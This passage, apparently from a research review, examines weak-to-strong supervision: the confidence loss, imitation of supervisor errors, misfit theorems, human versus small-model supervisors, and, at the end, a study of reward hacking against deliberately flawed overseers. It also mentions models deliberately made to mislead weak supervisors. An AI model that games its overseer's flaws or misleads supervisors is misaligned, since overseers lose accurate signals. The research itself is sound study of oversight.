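Steel's aflatoxin example includes the same kind of reasoning. Aflatoxins bind to DNA, and researchers found fewer of the resulting compounds in rats than in human cells. Trott notes that this suggests the effect in rats is a lower limit for the effect in people. Trott also points out a weakness in the comparison, since the human cells were in a laboratory dish and the rat cells were in living animals.

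The argument depends on the net bias. One large difference that makes an experiment too hard can outweigh several that make it too easy, so a researcher who wants to use R as an upper limit has to look for differences in both directions.

### Will naive RLHF scale poorly?

Burns and colleagues concluded that naive RLHF, which uses human judgments without further techniques to compensate for their flaws, will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. This is a discouraging conclusion, so the two disanalogies they named should strengthen it. The argument has four premises, although they did not set it out in this form:

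1. Plain finetuning on weak labels recovers little of the gap in reward modeling, usually about 10%.
2. The experiment is, on balance, no harder than the real task.
3. RLHF cannot do much better than its reward model allows.
4. Recovering so little of the gap would be a poor result for a superhuman model.

The first premise is a measurement, though the team found ways to improve on the measured result. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people had preferred, and this raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. When they also stopped training at the point where accuracy on ground truth was highest, the PGR reached about 30% to 40%. Neither result contradicts a claim about naive RLHF, and real supervisors would not have the ground-truth labels needed to choose the stopping point.

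The third premise is plausible but untested in this study, which left out reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also exploit a reward model's mistakes, so leaving it out probably made the test easier. That would strengthen the discouraging conclusion.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what counts as poor performance, because PGR is relative to the supervisor. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 10% gives a student with 63% accuracy. If the supervisor is 85% accurate and the ceiling is 95%, the same PGR gives a student with 86% accuracy, which might be good enough for some uses. The premise is more secure if "poorly" means far below what the model could do with correct labels.

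The second premise is the most open to dispute. Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage support it, but at least three other differences could make human supervision work better than the experiment suggests.

People know far more than GPT-2-level models. On the language tasks and in chess, the PGR rose with the size of the supervisor, so a supervisor as knowledgeable as a person might bring out more of the student's ability. The reward modeling results are less encouraging, since the PGR stayed low even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. In that task, greater knowledge might make the supervisor more accurate without much changing the share of the gap that the student recovers. The small models also had an advantage that people will lack on superhuman tasks, because they had been trained on correct labels for the task they were supervising.

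People can also decline to label answers they cannot judge. Training only on the rest would be a case of easy-to-hard generalization, which Burns and colleagues treated as a separate problem from their main setup, in which the supervisor labeled every example. The difference is smaller on the language tasks, where the supervisor gave probabilities and so could express doubt. Abstaining also helps only if people notice when they cannot judge an answer, and participants in the first sandwiching test sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence.

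Finally, people can consult colleagues, look things up, or ask a model to criticize an answer or break a problem into parts. The small supervisors could do none of this, so the experiment may underestimate what a well-supported human team could achieve. But Burns and colleagues said only that RLHF would scale poorly without additional work, and they regarded help from models as a complementary approach. If people with such help supervised a superhuman model well, this would count against the claim about RLHF only to the extent that the help was already part of ordinary RLHF.

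## Would stronger models copy their supervisors' errors more?

The worry about imitation saliency is that future models will easily predict their supervisors' mistakes, and that a model trained on the supervisors' labels will learn to make the mistakes it can predict. Burns and colleagues found strong evidence for the link between predicting mistakes and copying them, but they did not find that copying increased with capability. In their main experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes.

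### Larger students agreed less with wrong labels

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. After plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task, so the students shared some of their supervisors' mistakes.

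Suppose a supervisor answers 60% of two-choice questions correctly, and its student agrees with 90% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The two agree on 54% + 28% = 82% of all questions, far more than the supervisor's 60% accuracy. The student's accuracy is 66%, made up of the 54% where both are right and the 12% where it corrects the supervisor's mistake. The student outperforms its supervisor, but 28 of its 34 percentage points of error are mistakes the supervisor also made.

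The team found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's wrong answers than smaller students did. They called this surprising, because training rewarded every student for matching the weak labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. They suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. Researchers had reported something similar in distillation, where a model trained to reproduce another model's outputs often fails to match them closely even when it is large enough to do so.

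This trend is weaker evidence against the worry than it may seem. Two models can share a mistake because the question is hard for both, and a student about the same size as its supervisor would make many of the same mistakes even if it were trained on correct labels. A larger, more capable student gets more of these questions right, so its agreement with wrong labels would fall even if its tendency to copy stayed the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to check how often the strong ceiling model, which never saw the weak labels, makes the same mistakes. The trend does show that copying did not grow fast enough to cancel the benefit of greater ability.

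The trend also concerns the mistakes of small models, not those of people. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a study of models that simulate learners, gives a reason to think that more capable models are better at predicting people's mistakes. A model that plays the role of a weak student tends to answer too well because it draws on its own knowledge. When a model instead predicts how a particular learner will respond, the same knowledge makes the predicted errors more faithful. For example, to predict that a learner will find an average speed by averaging two speeds, the model has to know the correct method and where this learner departs from it. However, a model that is better at predicting human mistakes would not necessarily adopt them.

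### Students overfitted before seeing all the data

Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch, or pass through the data. With small gaps, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training. The fall was a form of overfitting, which usually means that a model has memorized its training examples, often over several epochs. Here the student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning something general about the supervisor's errors.

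To estimate the loss in performance, the team stopped each run at the point where accuracy on ground truth was highest. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and about 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. On reward modeling, the gain was about 5 points. The team called this stopping method cheating because it uses the correct answers.

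Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, but a large student with a weak supervisor could still lose accuracy it had gained early in training if it trained for too long.

### How the confidence loss works

The team's most successful remedy on the language tasks was the confidence loss, the added term that raised the median PGR to nearly 80%. It rewards the student for confidence even when the weak label disagrees. The full training objective for one example is

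L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability for one of the two answers, f_w is the supervisor's probability for the same answer, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target. The weight α sets how much the student's own prediction counts. Equivalently, the student trains toward a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂.

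Suppose the student gives a statement a 0.2 probability of being true, while the supervisor gives it 0.7. Plain finetuning pulls the student toward 0.7. If the student's prediction is instead rounded to 0 and given a weight of α = 0.75, the value the team used for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. The student then becomes slightly more confident that the statement is false.

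The team raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels had the most influence at the start, when the student was still learning what the task was. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as true. This relies on the datasets being balanced, and the team considered it practical only for classification with few classes. The confidence loss had little effect or hurt performance on some datasets and when the supervisor and student were close in size.

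Burns and colleagues confirmed that the method reduced copying. It lowered students' agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, using ground truth instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training gave an advantage of about 5 points, down from about 15 without the method. In a few cases, the student agreed with the ground truth more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. By contrast, several standard ways to limit overfitting brought no significant improvement, and adding random noise to the weak labels reduced copying but did not improve students' final accuracy.

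The method's weakness is that it reinforces the student's first guess regardless of where it came from. This helps if the guess reflects the student's own knowledge of the subject, but if the guess is a prediction of the supervisor's answer, the extra term makes the student more confident in the copied answer.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two equally accurate supervisors can be very different to learn from. For example, a student might face 1,000 two-way questions, 800 short and 200 long. It knows the right answers and can tell short questions from long ones. It sees enough of the supervisor's labels to learn how they relate to the right answers at each length, then gives whichever label the supervisor is more likely to give. Each of the supervisors below gets 200 questions wrong.

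| Supervisor's errors | Wrong on short questions | Wrong on long questions | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100% |
| More frequent on long questions | 120 of 800 (15%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 100% |
| Confined to long questions | 0 of 800 | 200 of 200 (100%) | 80% |

If the strong ceiling is 100%, the PGR is 1 with the first two supervisors and 0 with the last. This student is misled when the wrong label is more common than the right one for a type of question it can recognize. The middle supervisor's errors also follow a pattern, since it is worse on long questions, but that pattern is not enough to mislead the student. Real students learn less cleanly, so milder patterns can mislead them too.

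Burns and colleagues ran a controlled version of this comparison in Appendix E. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions, each a long list of numerical features. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was correct. When the team instead used correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to give the same accuracy, the student became far more accurate than its labels.

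They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was almost as accurate as that supervisor had been without the added errors, so it had filtered out the random errors but not the systematic ones.

In another experiment, the team went back to finetuning on the language datasets and created artificial supervisors, each with the same error rate as a real weak model. They started from correct labels and flipped the required number in different ways:

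- on randomly chosen questions
- on the longest or the shortest questions
- on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- on the questions where the ceiling model was most confidently correct

The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied greatly with the type of error. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students overfitted much faster than they did with a real weak model. With random errors, their accuracy often improved throughout training. With real weak models, students typically learned something useful at first and then overfitted. The team warned that error patterns that generalize well are easy to invent, but that we learn little from them about human supervision, which depends on the pattern of people's own errors.

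### Putting the weak label in the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added to every question a sentence in which a speaker gave the weak model's answer as an opinion and asked what the student thought. The student could then copy the supervisor by repeating that answer instead of having to predict it.

| Average PGR | Plain finetuning | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | About 0.2 | About 0.8 |
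| Weak label in the prompt | 0.002 | 0.046 |

Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its effect varied widely between tasks and averaged close to zero. A likely reason is the weakness described above. The extra term reinforces the student's own prediction, even when the student has just learned to repeat the opinion in the prompt.

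The test exaggerates the problem, since a real model would have to work out what its supervisor thinks and would sometimes get it wrong. But a model that could predict people's verdicts almost perfectly would be in nearly the same position as these students. It is therefore hard to treat the 80% figure as a forecast, because the confidence loss achieved it with supervisors whose errors were difficult to copy and lost nearly all of its benefit when the errors were easy to copy.

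### Why a perfect imitator gains nothing

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem that relates a student's improvement to its failure to imitate. They called this failure misfit, meaning the student's remaining error on the weak labels after training. The theorem concerns tasks with numerical answers. Let D(a, b) be the average squared difference between the answers of a and b. Then

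D(student, truth) ≤ D(supervisor, truth) − D(student, supervisor)

The last term is the misfit, so the student improves on its supervisor by at least that amount. The theorem depends on three assumptions:

1. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if finetuning changes only a final linear layer on top of a fixed representation.
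2. The set contains the true function.
3. Training finds the function in the set with the smallest average squared difference from the supervisor over the whole distribution of questions, not only over a sample.

In the proof, each function is a point, with the supervisor outside the convex set and the truth inside it. The trained student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them. Rearranging this gives the inequality.

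A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a misfit of zero and the same error as the supervisor, so it gains nothing. Suppose a supervisor's squared error is 10, and a linear student can represent errors that account for 3 of this but not the other 7. The student ends up with an error of 3. A later model with richer features that can represent all of the supervisor's errors would end up with an error of 10 after the same training. In this setting, the more of its supervisor's errors a student can represent, the less it gains from weak supervision.

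Charikar and colleagues tested the relationship on artificial data, molecular properties, essay scores and French reviews of public services, and the gain largely followed the misfit. A second theorem allows for limited data and for a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms to the result. The theory doesn't cover classification, which most of the weak-to-strong experiments used. Under its assumptions, misfit always moves the student toward the truth, whereas in classification a student can also overrule a correct label. The student in the 66% example above disagreed with its supervisor on 18% of the questions. It corrected the supervisor on 12% and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 6%, so its gain was only 6 points.

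Misfit is attractive for oversight because people can measure it without knowing the right answers. If the assumptions held, supervisors could put a lower limit on a model's improvement by checking how far it disagrees with them. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) show that this limit can fail when the student cannot represent the truth exactly. They constructed two situations in which the questions, the supervisors' labels and the students' answers are identical and only the truth differs. For one supervisor, the misfit is 1 in both situations, but the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one and 3 lower in the other. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two situations, but some correct labels can.

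### Does the ability to imitate lead to imitation?

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) reached a similar conclusion for classification in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their account, a student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. For example, a student that treats similar questions alike cannot copy a wrong label on one question without also changing its answers to similar ones that the supervisor labeled correctly. A sufficiently capable model might be able to tell these questions apart and copy the error without changing its other answers.

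Bayesian reasoning suggests that a model that can predict its supervisor's errors would eventually copy them. Suppose a student considers two hypotheses about how the weak labels arise. On the first, they are true answers with a 20% chance of error on each question. On the second, they are exactly what a particular flawed supervisor would say, so each label is certain. The student initially considers the second hypothesis a trillion times less likely. After 20 labels, of which 4 are wrong, the evidence favors the second hypothesis by about 22,000 to one, far too little to overcome the initial trillion-to-one odds against it. After 100 labels, of which 20 are wrong, the evidence favors it by more than 10²¹ to one, and the student should be almost certain that its task is to imitate the supervisor.

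This argument assumes that the student's hypotheses include an exact copy of the supervisor, which may not be true of a somewhat stronger model. Suppose a weak model is undecided between "always heads" and "always tails", and each label is sampled afresh from its prediction. The labels will look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that has both of the weak model's hypotheses, but not the fair-coin hypothesis, cannot reproduce this behavior. A student may therefore have to be much stronger than its supervisor to imitate it reliably. That would fit both the 2023 results, in which larger students copied less, and the fear that the trend will reverse when the gap grows further. One possible remedy is to limit the total weight of the weak labels, however many there are, so that they can identify the task for the student but cannot outweigh what it already knows.

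Formal models disagree about whether more weak labels help or hurt. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a supervisor and a student with the same capacity and training rule. The student outperforms its supervisor only when the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. It learns too little about the task if there are fewer, and inherits the supervisor's errors if there are more. They point to a large distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues that found the same decline in language models. Beyond some number of labeled examples, the student's advantage over its teacher shrank toward zero despite a large gap in capability.

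*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a case with the opposite result. The supervisor's labels are barely better than guesses, and the student can represent the supervisor perfectly. With enough weak labels, the student still approaches perfect accuracy, because the correct pattern is more prominent in its features than in the supervisor's and training favors prominent patterns. The model is highly simplified, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a student will always imitate its supervisor if it can; the outcome depends on whether the truth or the supervisor's behavior is easier for training to find.

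A student can also beat its supervisor for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identified three mechanisms in simple models. In one, the supervisor has fitted its own training data too closely, and the student corrects for this through stronger regularization, which keeps a model from fitting every detail. Only the third, in which the student learns easy features from the supervisor and relies on its own pretraining for the harder ones, resembles elicitation. If imitation became easier, it might weaken some of these mechanisms more than others.

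Predictable errors often arise from spurious correlations, in which a feature usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. In photographs, cows often stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may rely on the background and mislabel a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyzed what happens when a supervisor with this weakness labels data for a stronger student. They varied the share of unusual cases in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels. If the two shares are equal, the student always improves on the supervisor, given enough weak labels. If they differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

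The unequal case is probably more realistic for oversight. People learn to judge software from programs that people wrote, and their usual signs of quality may mislead them far more often when a superhuman model wrote the program. Liu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Retraining the student on only the examples where it was most confident consistently improved results on image benchmarks across ten pairs of models. Like the confidence loss, this method relies on the student's confident answers being mostly right.

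### When another feature is more salient than truth

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when that condition fails, using methods for unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard generalization. Even without a weak supervisor's labels, a method can pick out the wrong feature if that feature is more salient to the model than truth. They built datasets with three difficulties that ordinary benchmarks often lack, and ran the methods on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some methods used prompts, and others used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input.

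For the first difficulty, they took school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. An opinion reduced accuracy much more than superficial changes to the text did. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the added feature was extra punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and a change of grammatical tense usually lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

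The team also used political statements labeled separately for factual correctness and political stance. When the prompt was about political stance, every method's answers mostly matched it. When the prompt was about correctness, nearly all the methods still gave answers that matched political stance better than correctness. Similarly, on online comments, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

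The second difficulty was a training set with few or no examples of one kind. The task was to rank malicious sequences of computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones. A method's score was the probability that it ranked a random malicious sequence above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. It was a probe trained on easy comparisons of numbers instead of the unbalanced data, and it scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Imbalance was not always harmful. On mathematics problems, some probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but did worse when every solution was right.

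The third difficulty was questions without a definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments and checked whether the methods were less confident about the latter. If a method were equally confident about both, the mathematics would account for about 50% of the variation in its scores. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in their scores. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to which questions had a definite answer. Combining unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard methods, or combining several probes, helped only sometimes.

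The experiment with the agreeing character is the closest of these to imitation saliency. It shows that a model's representation of what somebody believes can interfere with attempts to find out what is true, even when nobody has trained the model to follow that belief. This supports the salience part of the worry and casts doubt on the idea that doing without human labels would avoid the problem. The failures would be hard to notice in practice, because people use these methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

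The study doesn't show that stronger models would copy their supervisors more. Canavan and colleagues didn't finetune any models or test any weak-to-strong methods, although they noted that the confidence losses in such methods resemble some of the techniques they tested. They also didn't measure whether more capable models are more easily distracted by other people's opinions. Most importantly, they didn't train a model on human labels. In the mathematics problems, the character's opinion was unrelated to the truth and to any training signal. Human labels would be right much of the time, which could help a model identify the intended task. But training on them would also reward the model for predicting people's opinions when people are wrong, which could make copying worse than anything in the study.

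To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to finetune models of increasing capability on human labels for questions with known answers. They could then compare how often each model repeats the human mistakes with how often it makes them when trained on correct labels instead. A difference that grew with capability would be direct evidence for imitation saliency.

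## Can a small model stand in for a human supervisor?

Researchers need labels from people to find out how readily models copy people's mistakes. Most experiments on weak supervision use labels from a small model instead, because they are much cheaper. Burns and colleagues warned that human and small-model labels may contain different types of errors. A student model might learn human errors more easily than a small model's, or it might more easily recognize them as errors.

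### What replacing people saves, and what it loses

Researchers proposed artificial sandwiching in 2022 mainly to save time. An experiment with human participants usually takes several weeks to set up, because the details of the procedure matter and often need many revisions. Even on very simple tasks, a participant may need tens of minutes for each question. If a weak model replaces the participant, researchers can try out a new procedure in a few hours. They can also choose the supervisor's weakness, for example by having a model that can read only short passages question another model that has read a whole book.

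When a small model replaces the human supervisor, researchers get no practice working with people, who will probably have some part in any real oversight process. The two models may also have no conflict for oversight to resolve. If they are a small and a large version of the same helpful assistant, they may differ only in ability. The small model's best strategy is then to ask the large one for the answer and accept it. Such an experiment rewards blind trust, so it can't show whether an oversight technique works.

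Researchers can get around this by making the stronger model unreliable on purpose. Many debate experiments assign one debater to argue for the wrong answer. In one proposal, a strong chess program advises a weak player and occasionally recommends a losing move that looks sound to a player at that level. But in both cases the researchers decide how the model misleads, and a model that learned during training to mislead people may do it differently.

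In the standard weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor's labels are produced without using the student's answers, so blind trust in the student is not a problem. Because the small model contributes only these labels, it is a good substitute for a person if its labels contain the same kinds of errors a person's would.

### Do small models make people's mistakes?

Language models' mistakes overlap somewhat with students' mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) used 3,202 multiple-choice questions with data on how many students had picked each answer. Every question had three wrong answers, so a model that erred at random would pick the students' most common wrong answer in a third of its errors. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, picked it in about 52% of its errors, and larger models in up to 59%. However, the probabilities that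 models gave to the wrong answers correlated only moderately with the students' choices (0.28 to 0.37), and much less when a model scored each answer without seeing the others.

This comparison covers only part of what matters for weak-to-strong experiments. On a two-way question there is just one wrong answer, so two supervisors make the same mistakes only if they miss the same questions. Studies of which questions people and models find hard have had mixed results:

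- **Sentences.** *Garden-path* sentences lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) reports that larger models came closer to people in which of these sentences they found hardest. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found a "sweet spot" across seven sentence structures. Very weak models failed on the difficult sentences and on the simpler versions used for comparison, and very strong ones succeeded on both. Only models in between had trouble mainly where people do.
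- **Exam questions.** According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), larger models converge on a shared view of which questions are difficult, and this view differs systematically from what students find difficult.
- **Everyday reasoning.** *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models often fail on the same items, and that changing a single word can make an item easier or harder for both.
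- **Word puzzles.** In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved, but the pattern was less clear for small models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed.

People and models can show the same effect but make different errors. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 open-weight models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One was the n-back task, in which participants say whether an item matches the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. Both people and models were sometimes fooled by lures, which are items that appeared recently but at the wrong distance. However, the models also gave far more false alarms on ordinary items than people did. Larger models did not consistently perform more like people. *Synthesizing symbolic models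 of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models' reasoning errors fell into much the same categories as people's, but that the order of the material affected models less strongly and less consistently.

A small model is therefore a reasonable substitute on some tasks and a poor one on others. Researchers can test people and candidate models on the same questions in advance, then choose a model that misses roughly the same ones as people do. But these studies compare how people and models answer questions, while a supervisor often has to judge an answer somebody else wrote. A person who would never have thought of a wrong answer may still accept it when it comes with a persuasive explanation.

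### Why it matters whether supervisor and student share errors

The effect of the supervisor's errors also depends on whether the student makes the same ones. The label confirms the student's mistake when both are wrong about the same question, but the two can correct each other when they are wrong about different questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap. It builds on an older measure called error consistency:

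k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 80% accurate would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, then k = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and both are wrong on 12% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

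They then ran weak-to-strong experiments with 12 pairs of open-weight models on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study, using the confidence loss. The more similar the supervisor and the untrained student were, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, since a supervisor that is much more accurate than the student also tends to be less similar to it. After the team controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for a modest share, about 12%, of the remaining variation in improvement. The result is only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

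The same experiments suggest that students learn new things from their supervisors as well as drawing on what they already know. The student was 71.9% accurate on questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling model got right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to elicitation of the student's existing knowledge. It was 42.2% accurate on questions that only the supervisor got right, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of the correct answers in this second group may be luck, since two training runs of the same model can also differ on hard questions.

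If supervisors do pass on knowledge, the strong ceiling is not the highest score a student could reach. The averages in the study were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling, trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student also used everything the supervisor knew | 89.2% |

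Calculated from these averages, the PGR is about 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one.

The small models in these experiments may be too similar to their students. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, are especially likely to give the same wrong answers. The supervisors and students in the 2023 experiments came from one family, with the same architecture and pretraining data. People presumably have less in common with a large model than smaller models from its family do, and they have information it lacks, such as what they want it to do. In this respect, human supervision could work better than the experiments suggest.

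But imitation saliency could cancel this advantage. A model may have learned that a popular belief about health is false and also that most people hold it. Under Goel and colleagues' measure, its disagreement with a human supervisor predicts a large gain, but the supervisor's error would also be easy for the model to copy. Only an experiment with human labels can show which effect is larger.

The overlap between models' mistakes may also grow. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If this continues, pairs of advanced models will become worse substitutes for a person supervising a model, unless people's mistakes also become more like the models'.

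### Experiments with labels from people

Burns and colleagues proposed having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results resembled those from small-model supervisors. No published study appears to have done this. The closest results come from Wen, Ankner and colleagues, who used human labels as a baseline for their unsupervised method.

One of their tasks was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Language models are much better at this than people. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, while a model given correct labels reached about 80%. The unsupervised method also reached about 80% without any external labels, but the model scored well below that when the researchers put the annotators' labels in its prompt as examples.

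This resembles a weak-to-strong experiment with human supervisors and a seemingly discouraging result, but the supervision was extremely poor. The annotators labeled only 48 training examples and got about 26 (53.8%) right, when guessing would have gotten 24 right on average. Such labels contain almost no information about the task, whatever kind of errors they contain. The researchers also prompted the model for this comparison, whereas a typical weak-to-strong experiment would finetune it on thousands of labels.

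The other comparison used Alpaca, a dataset in which people judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. One person labeled each training example, while the test labels were the majority verdict of four people. The student was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| Source of training labels | Accuracy on Alpaca |
|---|---|
| One human annotator per example | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
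| Unsupervised method | 68.0% |

GPT-4o's labels led to almost the same accuracy as human labels, so the model could replace the human annotators here. GPT-4o is not a small, weak supervisor, though. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also suggest that the human preferences it was trained on may limit how well it judges helpfulness.

The quality of human labels also varies with the people and the task. The team trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model trained on production-quality human labels and the other with a reward model trained by the unsupervised method. Another reward model scored their responses about equally on average, but the human-supervised assistant did better on mathematics and code and worse on chat and safety.

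None of these comparisons isolates the effect of human errors. To do that, researchers would have to train the same student on two sets of labels for the same questions, one from people and one from a small model of equal accuracy. Wen, Ankner and colleagues ran a similar control on their own method. They started with correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the method's labels. The model did substantially worse with this set. They suspect that the method's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. Labels from people and from small models could also differ in how well they fit the student's understanding, even when they are equally accurate.

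People will probably remain necessary as supervisors for some purposes, even if their labels are poor. In another test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The unsupervised method did no better than guessing, because that preference was not part of the model's concept of a good poem. A few labels from someone with that preference would have supplied information that the model's own knowledge could not.

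### Questions that are hard for people

Human supervisors make mistakes on difficult questions, so one option is to train only on easy questions and rely on easy-to-hard generalization. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles, using difficulty ratings based on how often people solve each puzzle on the website Lichess. They trained models on correct answers to puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300, then tested them on puzzles of all levels.

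The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Training had shifted them toward doing well on easy puzzles. Label errors cannot explain the failure, because every training label was correct. A human supervisor who wisely declined to label the hardest cases could have the same problem.

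Later results on school and university subjects were more encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and general knowledge. It used six human measures of difficulty, such as grade level, and one based on a model's errors. Training on easy questions often worked nearly as well as training on hard ones, and sometimes just as well. Easy data could be the better choice, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors.

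Not all the later evidence supports this. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a model that generated solutions to mathematics problems became less accurate when it was trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, and also when it was trained on hard problems and tested on easy ones. Training on the full range of difficulty gave the best results. This suggests that part of the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test problems rather than from difficulty itself. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also notes earlier studies in which hard training data led to better generalization than easy data.

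These studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* calculates it from model behavior, with no human ratings. For the language tasks in the 2023 study, Burns and colleagues called a question easy if even small models consistently got it right. They also had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty. The rankings matched human ratings fairly well on competition mathematics but agreed poorly with other measures on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rank long questions as harder, although the extra context could make them easier for small models.

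For oversight, "easy" should mean easy for people, because people will decide which answers they can judge. If researchers choose the easy questions by a small model's performance, they may include many that people would get wrong and leave out many that people could label reliably. Good results from training on those questions don't show that training on the questions people find easy would work as well.

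### Overseers with chosen flaws

Researchers can also give an artificial supervisor specific flaws and see which ones an oversight technique can handle. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. A language model gives a clue meant to suggest as many of six good words as possible and none of four bad ones. A simple program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad word. The true score is the number of good words it has guessed.

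The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters to please an overseer, which was a short computer program with one of three flaws:

- The lazy overseer ignores two of the good words, so it sometimes underestimates a clue.
- The negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, so it sometimes overestimates a clue.
- The biased overseer looks at every word but treats two of the bad words as only half as similar to the clue as they really are.

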